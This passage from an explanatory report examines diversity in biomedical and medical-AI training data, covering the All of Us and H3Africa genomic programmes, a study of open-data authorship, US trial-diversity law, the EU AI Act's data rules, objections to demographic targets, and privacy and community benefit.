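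The 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the definition includes women, older adults, people with disabilities and rural residents as well as racial and ethnic groups. Suppose that half of a country's adults are women, and that among the men a fifth are older, two-fifths belong to ethnic minorities and a seventh live in rural areas, with no link between these traits. The share of adults who fit none of the categories is then

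0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.86 ≈ 21%.

These proportions roughly match the US population, so about 79% of a random sample of US residents would count as "under-represented" before disability is included. Separate figures for each ethnic or ancestry group would be more informative.

Researchers' use of the data is better evidence that the programme widened the sample. Gouveia and colleagues used the data to compare the ancestry of Hispanic participants in California and New York, and others used them to test polygenic scores and variant effect predictors outside UK Biobank. Denny (2026), the programme's chief executive, reports in the presentation *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure* that the programme has submitted more than 40,000 variants to ClinVar, an archive used to train many predictors. The data have also contributed to a genetic test for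 the risk of eight cardiovascular conditions and to a prostate cancer risk model that is now in a trial of 5,000 veterans. NIH's announcement does not give the accuracy of either by ancestry group, so it is unclear how much people left out of earlier studies will benefit.

Recruited participants may also have incomplete data. Only about 482,000 of the 747,000 have an electronic health record in the dataset. If the other third includes many people who seldom see a doctor, studies that need both DNA and diagnoses will be less representative than the full cohort.

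The programme received $541 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and its budget had fallen by 72% by 2026, to about $150 million, according to Friends of All of Us Research Program's *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026), a supporters' letter asking Congress for more money. Other parts of NIH and two federal agencies added about $106 million in 2026, largely for research that interests them. For 2027, NIH expects an appropriation of $122 million, while the letter gives a figure of $113.8 million. The main cause of the fall is the end of a ten-year fund that Congress created in 2016, rather than the government's more recent campaign against diversity programmes.

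NIH reports that the cuts have reduced enrolment, scaled back data collection and delayed plans to recruit children. The programme had aimed to enrol a million participants by the end of 2026. Enrolment grew from about 880,000 in mid-May to 883,000 at the end of June, so reaching that goal would have required another 117,000 people in six months. One of the programme's priorities for 2026 is to have more than 300,000 participants actively engaged, about a third of those who have joined.

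### A programme led from Africa

All of Us can improve the data on Americans of African ancestry, but not on most of Africa's populations. Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) began after members of the African Society of Human Genetics approached NIH and Wellcome, a British research charity. NIH and Wellcome funded 51 projects led by African scientists over ten years, until the programme ended in 2022.

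The table compares the two programmes. The African figures come from H3Africa's own totals and from *Responsible governance of genomics data and biospecimens in the context of broad consent* (Rebai, Abayomi and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the committee that controls access to the data.

| | All of Us | H3Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $541 million in fiscal year 2023 alone | $176 million in total |
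| Participants | More than 888,000 | 118,065 |
| Whole genomes for other researchers | More than 535,000 | At most 1,389 |
| Who decides on access | NIH, through registration and training | A committee of nine members from across Africa |
| Typical wait | Can be under two hours | 57 days for a first reply |

H3Africa cost about $1,500 per participant, but this is a poor guide to the price of recruitment. The money also paid for laboratories, computing and training, and the projects sequenced few whole genomes. Even so, one team found more than three million previously unknown variants in the genomes of 426 people from 50 ethnolinguistic groups, according to the Fogarty International Center's *Resources developed by H3Africa endure beyond its end* (2022).

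African scientists have more say over these data than over most genomic data from the continent. The guidelines of H3Africa (2020) allow outsiders to use blood and DNA samples only if they work with African researchers and aim to build African research capacity. For data, the guidelines recommend collaboration but do not require it. The committee received 28 requests for data between December 2018 and June 2023, including 13 from the United States and six from Africa. By then it had approved 16 and rejected one outright on first review. In its first replies, it often asked applicants to show a collaboration with African scientists or explain how Africa would benefit.

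This control has limits. The funders required the projects to deposit their data in a European archive because Africa had no suitable facility. The small number of African requests may reflect a shortage of computing power and expertise, although Rebai and colleagues suggest that some African scientists may have obtained data from colleagues instead. All of Us, by contrast, has more than 25,000 registered researchers, partly because access is free and fast.

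Training may be H3Africa's most lasting result. *Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa)*, Troyer's final presentation to NIH, lists new or improved graduate programmes in bioinformatics at six universities, in Uganda, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Tanzania, which supported more than 100 students. Christian Happi, who led one H3Africa project, was the first African scientist to sequence an African SARS-CoV-2 genome. Researchers who can do such work locally need not send every sample abroad and can start studies that foreign funders have not thought of.

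They still need funding for those studies. H3Africa (2025) reports that the access committee has continued after the programme ended and is becoming a body that can oversee data from other African projects. Several of the follow-on grants that Troyer lists came from NIH, so US government decisions can still affect this research.

### Does open data widen who does research?

Public databases could be a cheaper way to diversify research, because researchers can use them without having a hospital's records of their own. Charpignon, who also led the study of medical journal authors described earlier, tested this with Celi and colleagues in *Diversity and inclusion* (2024). The study compared 2,307 papers on AI in critical care that used the open MIMIC or eICU databases with 2,912 that relied on private data, all published between 2010 and 2022. "Minority-serving institutions" are American colleges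 and universities designated for serving students from minority groups.

| | Open data | Private data |
|---|---|---|
| Authors based in low- and middle-income countries | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Papers with at least one such author | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| US authors at minority-serving institutions | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| Authors who were probably women | 27.8% | 30.8% |

Researchers from poorer countries and minority-serving institutions were thus better represented in the papers that used open data. But the share from poorer countries was still far below those countries' share of the world's population, which is about five-sixths. The result is also less certain than the table suggests, because 18% of the authors in the open-data group had no recorded affiliation, compared with 7% in the other group. Assuming that none of the papers with missing information had an author from a poorer country, the difference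 in representation was no longer statistically significant.

Open data did not bring in more women. Their share of authors was three points lower in the open-data group than in the private-data group, although the paper's abstract describes their participation as slightly larger with open data. The team used one-sided tests for greater diversity among users of open data, so a difference in the other direction could not count as significant. With about 24,000 authors of known gender, a three-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The gap was larger at minority-serving institutions, where women made up 21% of authors using open data and 35% of those using private data.

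Open databases plausibly let some people do research they could not otherwise have done, since a doctor in Kampala can use MIMIC without working at a Boston hospital. But this study cannot show how often that happens. Charpignon and colleagues acknowledge that budgets, topics and journals' fees may affect both the choice of data and the mix of authors. Preprint servers hosted at least 29% of the open-data papers, so some of the difference may come from where people publish.

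Widening access to a dataset does not add patients to it. New users may notice faults that earlier users missed, but the dataset's popularity also gives researchers less reason to collect local data.

No published evaluation appears to show that a more diverse team produced a measurably better dataset. Charpignon and colleagues cite evidence that groups with more varied expertise are better at finding or dealing with bias, but their own study measured neither bias nor data quality. The experiment with 400 engineers gave everyone ready-made data, and the studies of trial leaders compared who enrolled rather than how well a dataset served its purpose. H3Africa produced data that the world lacked, but it changed the scientists, the location and the budget at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

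### What the law requires

Rules can also change recruitment. The oldest of the main ones is the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which requires NIH to ensure that women and members of minority groups are included in the clinical research it funds, unless including them would be inappropriate for reasons such as their health or the purpose of the study. Cost is not an acceptable reason to leave them out of a clinical trial. Investigators must also design trials to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects these groups differently. NIH policy defines this as an unbiased analysis, and the trial need not have enough participants to detect a difference reliably.

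The Act is still law in late 2026, and an executive order cannot repeal it. But it does not cover trials that companies pay for themselves, including many of the large trials behind new drugs.

Congress tried to fill that gap in 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which requires companies to submit a *diversity action plan* to the FDA before the pivotal trials of a drug or device. The plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them, and describe how the company will meet them, according to *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A company that misses its goals can still apply for approval.

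The requirement has not yet taken effect. It applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, and the agency has published only a draft, in June 2024. The final version was due around June 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*. Instead, the FDA took the draft off its website in January 2025, after President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. It restored the draft on 12 February under a court order, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*. In August 2026 the FDA's page for *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) still marked it as a draft, below a notice from the administration rejecting the page's contents. BioCentury's *FDA clinical trial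 diversity policies in limbo* (2025) had warned that the agency may be unable to demand plans without final guidance.

Other American policies have changed more selectively. *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA reissued its draft guidance in January 2026 after deleting references to gender, diversity and intersex traits. The FDA kept its advice on recruiting and retaining women and on estimating treatment effects separately for each sex. Trial sponsors who follow the guidance should still produce better data on women, but it no longer mentions people with intersex traits.

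Funding decisions may matter more than the wording of guidance, because rules about the remaining studies cannot replace the data lost when a study of an under-represented group is cancelled. The government cancelled hundreds of projects on diversity and health disparities in early 2025, as described earlier. *A year after sounding the alarm, NIH dissenters say political influence is entrenched at the agency* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that NIH employees expect further upheaval after cuts to staff and grants. In *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026), experts say that NIH's total budget hides deeper disruption.

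Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates training data for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes much medical AI. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The article sets no numerical threshold for representativeness. Developers must also account for the place and setting where people will use the system, so a company that trained a program only on Boston patients would have to consider whether the data suit clinics in rural Portugal.

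EU privacy law is a practical obstacle to audits because it generally forbids processing data on ethnicity and health. Article 10 also lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access, record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

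These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year and allowing wider use of sensitive data to check for bias. Under either timetable, makers of these devices do not yet have to comply with Article 10 in late 2026.

### Objections to categories and targets

Most of these rules rely on racial and ethnic categories, which are poor proxies for biological differences. The 50 groups in the H3Africa genome study, for example, would all be "Black" on an American form. A trial could meet its goal for Black participants by recruiting only African Americans in Atlanta, yet give doctors in Namibia little information about their own patients.

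But racial categories also record how institutions treat people, which genetic data cannot show. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a hospital's algorithm underestimated Black patients' illness only because the hospital had recorded race. If the hospital had stopped recording it because race is not biological, the bias would have continued and been harder to find. The objection is therefore a weak reason to stop recording race, though it is a good reason to record ancestry or skin tone as well.

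A second worry is that companies may meet their targets without learning much about the groups they recruit. Suppose a company running a 300-person trial aims for 13% Black participants, close to their share of the US population, and meets the goal by recruiting 39. If a fifth of them have a side effect, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 33%, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the drug is safer or riskier for Black patients.

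Defenders of targets can reply that a goal at least makes a company plan where to recruit before it chooses its sites, and gives outsiders a figure to check. According to the FDA's guidance on sex differences, women's participation has improved in recent decades but remains too low in some fields. The 1993 Act may have contributed, but nobody can observe how participation would have changed without it. A better target would specify how precisely the trial should measure the drug's effect in each group, which would determine the sample size. This would cost more, and for small groups it may require pooling several trials.

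Regulators can also remove barriers without setting demographic targets. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* describes guidance on patients' general fitness, laboratory results and the waiting time after earlier treatment. Laboratory cut-offs that seem neutral can have unequal effects. For example, a trial that requires a minimum neutrophil count can turn away healthy people of African ancestry who carry the Duffy-null variant.

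### Privacy and who benefits

Collecting demographic data also puts privacy at risk, especially for the groups that most need better data. All of Us participants live in nearly all of the roughly 900 areas defined by the first three digits of a US postcode, and the June release has an average of about 830 people per area. Two sexes, ten age bands and five ethnic groups make 100 combinations, so each has about eight people per area on average. A common combination may have 50 people, but an elderly Native Hawaiian man in Maine may be the only person in his, and a neighbour could recognise him without seeing his name.

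All of Us removes direct identifiers, alters the dates in medical records, monitors what researchers do and publishes descriptions of their projects. Researchers analyse the data on a central platform and cannot download individual records. These safeguards reduce the risk but also require developers to use the programme's computers. The European approach of deleting sensitive data after use may prevent an outside auditor who doubts the developer's results from repeating the check.

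Refusing to collect ethnicity data would not fully protect people, since models can partly infer race from vital signs. It would also leave the developer with no easy way to check whether a program treats groups differently.

The last objection is that communities may supply data and get little in return. Mascalzoni and colleagues argue that consulting a community is an empty gesture unless the community can influence priorities and, where appropriate, veto a study. They point to the CARE principles, which Indigenous groups developed: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A tribe might, for example, allow research on diabetes in its members but refuse studies of where their ancestors came from.

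All of Us offers benefits mainly to individuals. It has returned DNA results to more than 277,000 people, or about three in ten participants. One man in his sixties with no relevant family history learned he carried a variant that can cause thyroid cancer, and doctors found and removed an early tumour. Such results are valuable, but they do not give his community a say in who uses its data or a share in any product. H3Africa's access rules go further, although Mascalzoni and colleagues note that the programme has no binding way to enforce its principles. An applicant can therefore promise to train African scientists and then fail to do so.

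Stricter conditions might prevent that but could also discourage people from using the data at all. Rebai and colleagues themselves warn against overly paternalistic committees. If a company building a genetic test faces months of questions about African data and almost none about European data, it may train on the European data alone, which would give African patients a less accurate test. A fast decision for applicants who already have an African partner would reduce this problem, as would funding for African teams to build the tests.
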